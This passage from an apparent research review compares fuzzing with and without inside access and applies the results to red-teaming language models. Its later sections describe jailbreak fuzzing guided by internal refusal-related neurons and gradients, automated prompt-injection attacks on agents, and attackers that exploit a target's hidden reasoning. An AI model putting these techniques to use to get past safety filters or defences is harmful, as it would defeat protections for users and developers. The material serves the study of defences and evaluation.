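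The most striking problem was how crashes were counted. The fuzzers found 57,142 supposedly unique crashing inputs for a program called cxxfilt. Klees and colleagues ran all of them on every later version of the program to see which repair stopped each crash, and found that nine repairs accounted for almost all of them. AFLFast found significantly more crashing inputs than AFL, but the difference in actual bugs was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

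The bugs in cxxfilt also varied widely in rarity, much as the power-law model in the previous section would predict. One bug accounted for 31,103 of the crashing inputs and another for only two. Every run found the same three common bugs, but no run found all nine.

*SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that many still ignored the guidelines on statistical tests and systematic errors. Attempts to reproduce the claims of eight papers revealed several other problems.

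### How well coverage predicts bugs

Coverage remains the most common measure of a fuzzer's performance, although *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) warns that it is insufficient without a count of bugs. A fuzzer can't find a bug in code that it never runs, but running the faulty code may not be enough. If a program has room for 100 characters and fails to check the length, inputs of 50 and 150 characters can take the same path, though only the second does any damage. Coverage measures only whether a fuzzer reaches a bug, so Magma, a benchmark that puts real bugs back into real programs, treats reaching, triggering and detecting a bug as separate steps.

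The data from Fioraldi and colleagues' experiment give some idea of how often this matters. AFL had higher median coverage than the score-based variant on all 24 programs for which FuzzBench reports coverage. At least one of the two found a bug in 17 of these programs. AFL found more bugs in 12 of them, the same number in 2 and fewer in 3. Coverage usually picked the better fuzzer, then, but it was a poor guide to the size of the difference:

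| Program | AFL's coverage relative to the variant's | Bugs: AFL | Bugs: variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| libxml2 | 1.6 times | 13 | 2 |
| zstd | 2.1 times | 1 | 1 |
| libarchive | 3.0 times | 0 | 0 |
| PHP interpreter | 1.3 times | 4 | 12 |

Klees and colleagues recommend treating coverage as a secondary measure for this reason. Coverage is even less reliable for evaluating a fuzzer that uses it to choose inputs, because we should expect a fuzzer to score well on a measure it optimises. Similarly, a red team that can see a filter's danger scores may become very good at lowering them without getting any more dangerous information out of the model.

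### When blind fuzzing keeps up

Good seeds can provide much of the benefit of coverage feedback. A valid video used as a seed already contains the right signature, so the fuzzer doesn't need to discover it one byte at a time. The closest equivalent in red-teaming is a collection of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. If both teams in an experiment have such a collection, inside information may add little.

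Knowing the format of the input helps in a similar way. A fuzzer that builds files from a grammar, a set of rules for what a valid file looks like, can write the four-byte signature correctly on its first try. But a grammar also restricts the search. *AFLNet Five Years Later* (2024), a paper on a fuzzer for network servers, gives an example of a tool that builds messages from a written specification and misses a behaviour the specification left out. AFLNet instead alters recordings of real traffic.

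Speed matters most for shallow bugs. Suppose tracking coverage doubles the time per run. If one input in 100 triggers a bug directly, feedback has no intermediate steps to reveal, and the guided fuzzer takes twice as long to find the bug. For the bug behind the four-byte check, feedback cuts the number of runs a millionfold, so doubling the time per run hardly matters. Abarajithan and colleagues describe a comparison on the communication network inside a chip that fits this pattern. Random testing within rules written by engineers reached an easy set of targets faster than fuzzing did, but fuzzing reached harder targets that random testing missed within the budget.

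Finally, a program's replies may show how far a test has progressed, even without inside access. Many servers send a status code with each reply, such as the 230 that a file server sends after a successful login. AFLNet, which also uses ordinary code coverage, infers the server's state from these codes and keeps message sequences that lead to new states. A chatbot that complies with part of a harmful request gives testers similar information. Inside access should help more against a chatbot that always sends the same refusal, because its replies don't show whether an attack is getting closer to working.

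### How large the gains are

The table compares each result with that of the same or a similar fuzzer without the signal. A dash means the comparison gives no usable figure.

| Setting | Inside signal | Gain in coverage | Gain in bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-byte check (calculated) | Notice of each correct byte | Passes the check in a millionth of the runs | The same, for a bug just behind the check |
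| Klees and colleagues: FFmpeg, empty seed | Edge coverage | – | Median crashes rise from 0 to 382.5 |
| Klees and colleagues: FFmpeg, valid seed | Edge coverage | – | Median crashes fall from 5,000 to 102, probably with many duplicates in the first figure |
| Fioraldi and colleagues: 25 programs | Keeping all new coverage, not just record scores | 34% | 22% |
| Fioraldi and colleagues: 25 programs | Counts of how often each edge ran | 3% | −1% |
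| Wu and colleagues: 21 programs | Constants from the code | 10% | – |
| *PILOT*: 10 programs | Reports of functions reached | Removing it loses 18% of function coverage and 28% of branch coverage | – |
| *FunFuzz*: two compilers | Coverage scores | 25,933 and 47,888 lines | – |
| Encarsia: two processor fuzzers | Hardware coverage | – | None |

The gains of several orders of magnitude are reductions in the effort needed to get past a particular barrier made of small, visible steps. Averages over many programs show much smaller gains, roughly 10% to 40% in coverage and about 20% in bugs found. Counting how often each edge ran adds almost nothing to either. These figures are compatible with the large ones because some programs have no such barrier, and good seeds often get the fuzzer past it before the test begins. Böhme and Falk's results also imply that a fuzzer that finds 22% more bugs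 in 23 hours might save far more than 22% of the time needed to find any given bug.

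## Security testing with and without source code

A fuzzer with coverage feedback learns which code an input reached, but not which input would have reached something else. White-box fuzzing works this out from the program's own instructions. Molnar, in *Whitebox Fuzzing*, gives the example of a program that reads a 32-bit number *x*, adds 3 and hits a bug if the total is 13:

1. The fuzzer runs the program on an arbitrary input, say *x* = 5. The program compares 8 with 13 and carries on.
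2. The fuzzer redoes the calculation with a symbol in place of the 5, and records the condition for taking this path, which is *x* + 3 ≠ 13.
3. It reverses the condition to *x* + 3 = 13 and passes it to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations.
4. The solver returns 10, and the fuzzer runs the program on 10 and triggers the bug.

This gets past single-step comparisons that coverage feedback can't break into smaller steps, since a near miss such as *x* = 9 gives the same coverage as *x* = 5.

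A program can have too many paths for a white-box fuzzer to try them all. Another of Molnar's examples checks four characters in turn, and since each check can pass or fail, there are 16 paths. Forty independent checks would give about a trillion. Solving for an input also usually takes far longer than flipping a few bits at random, so white-box fuzzing has a high *c* in Böhme and Paul's terms.

### SAGE at Microsoft

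Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2012) write in *SAGE* that hackers find vulnerabilities in two main ways, by inspecting a program's compiled code and by black-box fuzzing. Their white-box fuzzer, SAGE, automates some of the reasoning a person would do when inspecting the code. It works on the compiled program without the source code, so anyone with a copy of the software could run a similar tool.

*Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* reports that SAGE detected the Windows vulnerability MS07-017 without any knowledge of the file format, after extensive black-box fuzzing and source-scanning tools had missed it. SAGE also found more than 30 new bugs in shipped Windows programs, including image processors and media players.

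Microsoft then ran SAGE for more than 500 machine-years on hundreds of applications between 2007 and 2013, according to *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2013). The paper credits white-box fuzzing with one-third of all the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7.

SAGE's share of the bugs is impressive, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison, because it depends on the order in which the tools ran. Suppose black-box fuzzers can find 60 bugs and SAGE can find 60, with 30 in common. SAGE gets credit for one-third of the 90 bugs if it runs last and two-thirds if it runs first. The share also doesn't adjust for how much computing time each method received. It is much better evidence that SAGE found bugs other methods missed than of how many more bugs a white-box fuzzer finds in the same computing time.

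### One tool in two modes

Web interfaces allow a closer comparison. Many online services have a REST API, an interface through which other programs send them requests. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), the open-source tool EvoMaster is one of the few tools for testing these interfaces that can work with or without access to the code. In black-box mode, it generates mostly random requests that fit the interface's published description. In white-box mode, it also tracks which code runs and which database commands the service executes, and uses this information to evolve its requests.

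In *Open Problems in Fuzzing RESTful APIs* (2022), EvoMaster's makers compared the modes using ten one-hour runs on each of 19 services. An independent comparison, *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022), tested ten tool configurations on 20 services, also with ten one-hour runs each.

| Study | Measure | Black-box mode | White-box mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Open Problems in Fuzzing RESTful APIs* | Lines of code covered | 45.4% | 52.9% |
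| | Faults per service | 36.5 | 39.9 |
| *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* | Lines of code covered | 45.4% | 52.8% |
| | Distinct server errors per service | 16.4 | 33.3 |

The gains in coverage are almost identical, but white-box mode found 9% more faults in one study and twice as many errors in the other. The definition of a fault may explain part of the difference. The independent study counted only server errors, and counted two separately if different chains of function calls led to them. According to *White-Box and Black-Box Fuzzing for GraphQL APIs* (2022), EvoMaster's own count can also include replies that don't match the interface's description, and a tool may not need the code to provoke those. The two studies also tested different but partly overlapping sets of services.

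The 9% average is misleading because one industrial service accounts for almost three-quarters of the total gain. On that service, white-box mode found an average of 48.1 faults and black-box mode found 1.0. Without that service, the average improvement falls from 3.4 faults to 0.9. White-box mode found significantly more faults on nine services and significantly fewer on three. On a service called ocvn-rest, it covered 24.8% of the code, compared with 35.3% in black-box mode, because its scoring of partial progress gave it no useful direction and it got stuck.

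EvoMaster's developers suggest that black-box mode finds faults so well because many services crash as soon as they receive an invalid value, and random requests contain many such values.

The choice of black-box tool also affected coverage more than access to the code did. Average coverage for seven black-box tools in the same study ranged from 33.6% to 56.8%, a spread of 23 percentage points, while access raised EvoMaster's coverage by 7.5 points. On the rest-ncs service, access raised EvoMaster's coverage from 61.9% to 93.0%. But Schemathesis, another black-box tool, reached 94.1% without access, although the researchers measured its coverage with different software. A comparison of only EvoMaster's two modes on this service would therefore miss that a better black-box tool could deliver a similar gain.

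Some obstacles required simpler knowledge. One service in the independent study required an email address to contain an "@", which a person would have known to include, but the tools failed to get past this check even in 24 hours. The researchers also wrote a small program that searched the documentation of two hard-to-test services for suggested input values and found them for 934 of 2,923 parameters. But where the published description didn't match the service, tools sent invalid requests or none at all.

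### Reading the code and attacking the program

When people do the testing, the biggest difference is in which flaws they find. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) tested nine versions of the same small social website, each built by a different professional team in 30 hours from the same specification, in Java, Perl or PHP. Finifter read the source code of all nine versions in about 26 hours and confirmed each suspected flaw by exploiting it. The researchers then attacked the running websites with Burp Suite, an automated penetration-testing tool that tries known types of attack against a live system.

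The code review found 71 vulnerabilities and Burp Suite found 39. Only 19 were found by both, and 18 of those were in a single Perl version that had no protection against cross-site scripting, an attack that runs malicious code in another user's browser. In the other eight versions, the two methods found a total of 58 vulnerabilities, of which only one was found by both.

A rough calculation shows how odd this is. If two methods find flaws independently, and all flaws are equally easy to find, the total number of flaws is about

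$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m},$$

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers that each method found and *m* is the number that both found. In these eight versions the reviewer found 41 and the tool found 18, which implies 738 flaws in fewer than 18,000 lines of code, or one every 24 lines. The estimate rests on a single shared flaw, but even three would imply 246. It's more plausible that the two methods were looking at largely different kinds of flaw.

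Sixteen of the flaws that only the reviewer found, such as insecure password storage, affected a whole website. An attacker sending requests from outside is unlikely to see how a site stores its passwords. Similarly, a red team with only a chat window can't tell whether anyone at the company reads the conversations a filter flags.

The reviewer also missed 20 flaws that Burp Suite found. Eight were in framework code, the ready-made components that the teams had built on, where access to the source didn't help because the reviewer hadn't read it. For another eight, the reviewer had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program, so they could find flaws of that kind but didn't do so consistently.

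### Larger systems, smaller overlap

*Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Austin, 2011) compared four security testing methods on two medical records systems. One was static analysis, in which a tool scans the source code for suspicious patterns without running it. The other three attacked the running system, one with an automated tool, one with testers improvising from experience, and one with testers following a written plan.

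Static analysis found 1,371 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which the automated attacks also found 5, the improvised attacks 5 and the planned attacks 6. A follow-up, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third system and reached the same conclusion, describing the sets of vulnerabilities that the techniques found as "largely orthogonal".

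The planned attacks found only 100 vulnerabilities, but 83 of them were design flaws that static analysis missed. Most were failures to keep a proper record of who had done what. The testers with less access to the code found the deeper problems, contrary to the usual expectation. A scanner that looks for bad code can't easily detect a missing feature, but a tester can perform an action and check whether the system logged it.

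*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Static analysis found 823 vulnerabilities and the three methods that attacked the running system found 211 in total, with only one vulnerability in both groups.

| Study | Systems | Found from source code | Found by attacking the running system | Found both ways |
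| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finifter and Wagner | 9 versions of one website | 71 | 39 | 19 |
| Austin | 2 medical records systems | 1,371 | Up to 844, including duplicates | At most 16 |
| Elder and colleagues | 1 medical records system | 823 | 211 | 1 |

In the OpenMRS study, static analysis found more than four times as many vulnerabilities as 62 students improvising attacks, but most of its findings were minor. It found 142 of the more severe vulnerabilities, while the students found 165. The students found 119 of the 150 more severe "injection" flaws, in which a system treats an attacker's input as a command.

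### How much of the difference comes from access

None of these studies isolates the effect of seeing the code, because the testing method changed along with access to it. Finifter and Wagner compared a person who had the source code with an automated tool that didn't. To separate the effect of access from the effect of method, they would also have needed a person attacking the websites without the code.

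Low overlap can also occur between testers with identical access. Elder and colleagues used two static-analysis tools, which found 598 and 235 vulnerabilities, with only 10 in common. So the tiny overlap between static analysis and the other methods can't be due to access alone. But the methods that attacked the running system overlapped more with each other. Other methods also found 26 of the 37 vulnerabilities that the planned attacks found, and static analysis found at most one of those 26. We'd expect this if working from the code and working from outside expose different flaws.

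Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers match the two methods' findings. Ceccato and Scandariato (2016), in *Static Analysis and Penetration Testing from the Perspective of Maintenance Teams*, explain that a static tool reports the line of code where the damage could happen, while a penetration-testing tool reports the web address and the malicious input. Researchers have to trace one to the other to see that both reports describe the same flaw. In one of Austin's systems, all database queries went through a function that didn't check its input properly, and static analysis reported 984 separate vulnerabilities involving database commands. The automated attacks found 214 of the same type, but Austin counted none of them as matches. A developer might reasonably regard much of this as one problem that both methods had found.

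### Time, false alarms and repairs

Results differ on which method is quickest. Scandariato and colleagues (2013), in *Static analysis versus penetration testing*, had nine participants analyse two open-source blogging programs, and found that static analysis revealed more vulnerabilities in less time than penetration testing. Austin found that automated attacks were faster than static analysis, revealing 22 and 71 vulnerabilities per hour of human work on the two systems in that study, against about 3 and 32. In Elder and colleagues' study, students found an average of 2.2 vulnerabilities per hour by improvising attacks, 1.2 with static analysis and 0.6 with automated attacks.

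False alarms account for much of static analysis's poor results in Austin's study. On one system, the tool raised 2,315 security alerts that took 18 hours to check, and only 50 were real. The pattern was reversed in the 2022 OpenMRS study, where only 20 of 962 static-analysis alerts were false, while one of the automated attack tools raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false. The amount of effort that testers with inside access waste on false alarms therefore isn't fixed, and a measurement from one generation of tools may not apply to the next.

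The counting rules matter here too. Automated attacks on OpenMRS produced about 34 genuine alerts for every distinct vulnerability, and Elder and colleagues suspect that Austin's earlier study counted alerts as vulnerabilities. At the same ratio, its 732 findings from automated attacks would represent only about 21 distinct vulnerabilities.

Reports from tools that read source code don't necessarily make vulnerabilities easier to fix. Ceccato and Scandariato asked master's students to repair vulnerabilities that both static analysis and penetration testing had detected, using a report from one or the other. On one blogging program, students with penetration-testing reports got all eight of their repairs right, while students with static-analysis reports got three of six right. The first group also completed 2.8 correct repairs per hour, compared with 0.8 for the second. On the other program,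 neither kind of report had a significant advantage. This is weak evidence because the study had only 12 students, but a plausible explanation is that a penetration-testing report includes an attack that developers can rerun to check their repair.

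## Coverage measures for neural networks

Coverage feedback helps a fuzzer because different inputs run different parts of a program. A neural network carries out essentially the same multiplications and additions on every input, and only the numbers change. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input ran 100% of the code for most of the networks it tested. A fuzzer that kept only inputs reaching new code would therefore keep just the first one.

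### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues suggested looking at neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit that computes one number from the outputs of earlier neurons. It counts as covered once its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. For a set of neurons *N*, a test set *T* and a threshold *t*,

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\left|\{n \in N : \max_{x \in T} f(n,x) > t\}\right|}{|N|},$$

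where *f(n, x)* is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*. The random input that ran all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons, which leaves plenty of room for feedback.

Suppose a network sorts photos into cars and faces, and has four neurons that respond to wheels, redness, noses and eyes. The threshold is 0.5.

| Photo | Wheel | Red | Nose | Eyes | Coverage so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
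| Red car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Ordinary face | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Clown with a red nose | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 100% |

Pei and colleagues use the clown as an example of a rare input that random testing would miss, because few photos activate "red" and "nose" together. But the first two photos already cover all four neurons, so neuron coverage would not guide a fuzzer toward the clown, even if the network mistakes the clown for a car.

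DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and uses gradients to search for changes to an input that make the networks disagree and activate neurons that no earlier input has activated. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the right answer. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a self-driving system steered into a guardrail when the scene was slightly darker. DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random inputs. That figure doesn't measure errors, and the tool also searched directly for disagreements, so it's unclear how many of the errors it found because of coverage.

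*TensorFuzz* (2018) stayed closer to ordinary fuzzing. It alters inputs at random and keeps one if its activations are far enough from those of every earlier input. This can register an unusual combination such as the clown's, but the tester has to set the minimum distance.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that the errors were found mostly because the tests searched for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a network. Such inputs appeared throughout the space that the coverage measures divide, so a search for them would succeed whether or not it raised coverage. A year later, Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term to existing attack algorithms to increase neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects and looked less natural. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) reports their conclusion that raising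 neuron coverage may not be a meaningful goal for generating tests.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites early experiments that found no significant correlation between coverage and either a network's performance or its robustness to attack. It also argues that high coverage means the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training, so tests can score well even if they miss the same things the training data left out. This argument would also apply to better coverage measures.

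*NPC* (2022) points out that a coarse coverage measure misses some of the network's decision logic, while a very fine one needs a huge number of inputs. Later data on language models shows both extremes. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), 5,000 ordinary inputs covered 100% of the neurons in BERT, an older language model, at a threshold of 0.25, so a fuzzer using that measure would keep no further inputs. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) counted distinct patterns of most-active neurons in Llama 2. In the model's attention layers, 1,500 ordinary prompts produced 1,500 patterns, so a fuzzer using this measure would keep nearly every input.

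Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, responded to the critics by measuring whole layers. Their criterion, NLC, measures how the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, separately and together, across the test set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests, and can depend on the order of the tests. In Ren and colleagues' results, for example, adding 5,000 inputs that made Llama 2 give wrong answers reduced its NLC score from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177, depending on the attack. An input close to the average of the earlier ones lowers the variance, even if it exposes a failure.

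### Jailbreaks and merely unusual prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks change coverage. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added 500 more of various kinds. Across four language models, adding jailbreaks raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 15.2%, compared with 3.2% for paraphrases of the ordinary prompts.

The largest rise in coverage (24.1%) was in Pythia, which has no safety training and so no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions in the attack prompts may explain the rise in such models. The higher coverage may therefore reflect odd wording as much as failure.

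Ren and colleagues compared input alterations that changed the model's answer with similar alterations that didn't. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that didn't. In models of the type used for chatbots, for example, one coverage measure rose by 0.221 with the alterations that caused errors and by 0.216 with the harmless ones.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to remove the irrelevant activity. They ran 100 harmful prompts through each model and extracted the 64 directions along which its activations varied most. They measured how thoroughly a test set covered those directions, which they treat as safety concepts. Adding harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones raised the average of five neuron-level measures by 22% on one benchmark and 43% on another, but raised coverage of the safety concepts by only 1% and 3%.

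In one sorting task, choosing prompts by neuron coverage did worse than chance. Half of the prompts in the pool were useful tests, and the rest were paraphrases or harmless requests, so choosing half the pool at random should give a selection that is about 50% useful. Choosing by neuron-level coverage gave 25% on one benchmark and 38% on the other, while choosing by safety-concept coverage gave between 66% and 75%. Ordinary requests about cooking or travel activate many new neurons, so a tester who relies on neuron coverage ends up selecting these harmless requests.

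### Gains at equal budget

Sorting existing prompts is easier than finding new failures. Zhou and colleagues tried the latter on a small scale with Llama 2, using GPT-4 to rewrite jailbreak prompts over five rounds. They compared choosing the prompts for the next round by coverage with choosing them at random. Ren and colleagues ran a larger experiment on text classifiers, altering 1,000 starting inputs with synonyms, changes of tense and repetition. They counted an altered input as a failure if it changed the classifier's answer.

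In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) replaced coverage with a score for how strongly a model seems to recognise a request as harmful. They paired harmful and harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so that the template's style couldn't reveal which requests were harmful, and selected neurons whose outputs consistently differed between the two. A simple classifier turns those outputs into an alarm score between 0 and 1. The fuzzer alters the template's wording and favours versions that lower the score.

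| Experiment | Budget for each method | Without the inside signal | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | 250 new prompts | 12 successes at round five | 32 |
| Ren and colleagues, neuron coverage | 10,000 altered inputs | 1,589 failures | 1,604 |
| Ren and colleagues, three measures combined | 10,000 altered inputs | 1,589 failures | 2,045 |
| Xu and colleagues, alarm score | Same number of candidates | 4% of harmful requests | 21% |
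| Xu and colleagues, alarm score and its gradients | Same number of candidates | 4% of harmful requests | 99% |

Luck may account for part of the gap in Zhou and colleagues' result, because the coverage-guided version already led by 6 to 2 in the first round, before coverage had influenced which prompts GPT-4 rewrote. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, neuron coverage alone added less than 1%, while combining it with two measures of whether neurons leave their normal range added 29%. But that experiment's budget was measured in inputs, not time, and the combined method took about 265 seconds on classifiers and more than two hours on models that generate text.

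The increase from 4% to 21% is the clearest measurement here of how much a graded signal from inside the model helps. Both versions altered words at random positions in prompts for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but one used a graded score while the other learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. Because the model refused almost everything, success or failure alone rarely distinguished one attempt from another. The further rise to 99% came from using gradients to choose which words to alter, which requires more access than reading a score.

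Xu and colleagues also compared their full method with existing black-box attacks, but the budgets were not equal. The full method found jailbreaks for 96% of harmful requests on GPT-OSS-20B, while the best black-box method, LLM-Fuzzer, found them for 48%. On Gemma 3, a less resistant model, the full method and two black-box methods all reached 100%. This fits the theoretical prediction that inside information helps more when failures are rare.

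### Seeking variety from outside

Testers can also build a kind of coverage map without seeing inside the model. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, which sorts attack prompts into a grid by features such as the type of harm and the style of attack. The program takes a prompt from one cell and asks a language model to rewrite it for another, for example by turning a role-play about fraud into one about hacking. A second model judges whether the new prompt is better than the one already in that cell. Keeping a prompt for each cell preserves attacks that a search for the single best prompt would discard, much as a fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code.

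Making attacks more varied can make them less successful. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes this trade-off in earlier automated methods and tries to reduce it by training several specialised attackers instead of one. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor to Rainbow Teaming, reports better attack success and computational efficiency than existing approaches.

*AutoPI* (2026) applies the idea of coverage to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. It works through a published list of attack techniques, then uses a language model's judgements to improve the attempts that failed. A technique counts as covered only if an attack using it succeeds. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI covered over 90% of the techniques, while no other attacker in the comparison covered more than 65%.

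This definition avoids neuron coverage's main weakness, since a harmless prompt can't raise the score. But the score only counts techniques already on the list, so a red team gets no credit for inventing a new one. A fuzzer that builds files from a grammar is limited in much the same way. An inside signal might help with new techniques, but Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include Rainbow Teaming or its successors, so it doesn't show whether their method would beat a black-box search designed for variety.

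### Which of fuzzing's conditions hold

Fuzzing gets its large gains from feedback that takes little computation, shows partial progress and has some connection to failure. Neural networks can provide feedback with little computation, since a model computes the alarm score while processing a prompt, before it generates a reply. On GPT-OSS-20B, LLM-Fuzzer generated an average of 304 replies per jailbreak found, while Xu and colleagues' method generated one. The difference in time was much smaller, 134 seconds compared with 73, because scoring and altering prompts also take time.

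The alarm score also shows partial progress. Xu and colleagues sorted 4,000 jailbreak attempts on each of three models into ten groups by score, and lower-scoring groups almost always had higher success rates. Neuron coverage is also graded, but it measures progress towards activating neurons. In a program, an input has to pass the signature check to reach the bug behind it, but activating a new neuron doesn't bring a jailbreak closer in any comparable way.

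Neuron coverage mostly does not meet the condition of being connected to failure. The alarm score meets it for jailbreaks, but only because the tester supplied thousands of examples of harmful requests. When Xu and colleagues used randomly chosen neurons on Llama 3.1, the method found jailbreaks for 16% of requests instead of 100%. Wei and colleagues' measure also depends on its examples. Test prompts from categories of harm missing from the initial examples scored 25% lower than prompts from the included categories.

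AFL needs no examples of bugs, so it can find kinds that nobody anticipated. A score trained to detect harmful requests probably won't guide a tester to requests that make a model leak private records or invent a source, since those requests may look innocent. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret, might provide a broader measure. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses them to list the task-relevant features that a dataset fails to activate, then generates data to fill the gaps. But its aim is more varied data, and it is an open question whether the same list would lead a red team to new failures.

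## Automated attackers told about the system or shown its scores and reasoning

Xu and colleagues' alarm score comes from a model's activations, which outsiders can't read in a closed model. Developers can share other inside knowledge without giving access to the model's internals, such as the system prompt, the model's reasoning or the scores from its filters. Automated attackers are well suited to measuring how much each item helps, because a researcher can run the same attacker twice and change only the information it is given. Most of the experiments below use prompt injection against agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser.

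### Names, system prompts and tools

The simplest of these experiments tests whether an attack works better when it gets the names of the user and the model right. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 629 test cases in which an agent comes across an attacker's instructions while working on a task for its user. The standard attack is a message that claims to come from the user and addresses the model directly, and the paper tested the effect of correct names in this message on GPT-4o. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-4o as a banking agent and attacks that tried to extract personal data.

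| Names in the attack | Success rate: Debenedetti and colleagues | Success rate: Alizadeh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

Knowing both names added 1.9 percentage points to the attack success rate in the first experiment and 4.1 in the second. The second gain made attacks about a third more likely to succeed, although the paper reports it as "4.1%". Either gain could be mostly chance. In the first experiment, a success rate near 46% on 629 cases has a margin of error of about four points. The second paper's main banking experiment had 64 combinations of task and attack, and if the test of names used the same ones, 4.1 points is fewer than three extra successes.

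A wrong guess had a much larger effect, halving the success rate in the first experiment. The value of knowing a name therefore depends on what the attacker would have done without it. Knowing the user's name added 0.3 points for an attacker who would otherwise have left it out, and 22.9 points for one who would otherwise have got it wrong. Trial and error also helped more than the correct names did. Debenedetti and colleagues raised the success rate by about 10 points by using whichever of four wordings worked best for each task.

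A full system prompt contains much more than two names and may describe the tools the model can use. Few experiments, if any, seem to vary only whether the attacker knows the prompt.

The nearest evidence comes from *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which describes a contest where 839 human attackers tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The organisers told contestants how the defences worked and which stages each submission had passed. They withheld the system prompt, the exact markers that separated emails from instructions, and the names of the assistant's tools. The contestants submitted 208,095 distinct attacks, of which about 3,000 evaded the defences and triggered the message. Attackers can therefore succeed without the system prompt, but because no group of contestants had it, the results can't be used to estimate how many more attacks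 would have worked with it, or how much sooner.

Many of the attacks probably didn't depend on details of that assistant. Attacks from the contest succeeded 28% to 45% of the time when Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted them to file-management tasks.

A description of the whole deployment might help an attacker more than the system prompt. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, gave OpenAI's automated attacker a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, along with a simulation to practise on. The attacker then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. The test was realistic, but there was no second run without the description or the simulation, so practice may have helped the attacker more than the description did.

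### The target's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this text from users. After a failed attack, an attacker who can read the reasoning can learn whether the target detected the attack and what revealed it.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much this helps. They build on adaptive attacks like those Nasr and colleagues used to defeat twelve defences in 2025. Their attacker is a group of 16 agents that share notes and can see each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents try to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user asks for a tutoring session and the agents try to make the target record a set of blood pressure readings. The researchers switched off the protections outside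 the Gemini models, so the results describe the models alone.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 150 attempts. In the last column, the attacker is a stronger model and cannot see the target's reasoning.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, reasoning hidden | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, reasoning visible | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, reasoning hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
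| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 32% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 8% | 13% |

Seeing the reasoning helped against all four targets, but a gain of 2 points means only two more scenarios and could easily be luck. The result for Gemini 4 Argon is more convincing, since a split of 8 to 0 would occur less than 1% of the time if the reasoning made no difference. (In another run with the reasoning hidden, the same attacker succeeded about 1% of the time.) The results partly fit the prediction that inside information helps more when failures are rare, but Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash were about equally hard to attack with their reasoning hidden, and seeing it added 2 points against one and 12 against the other.

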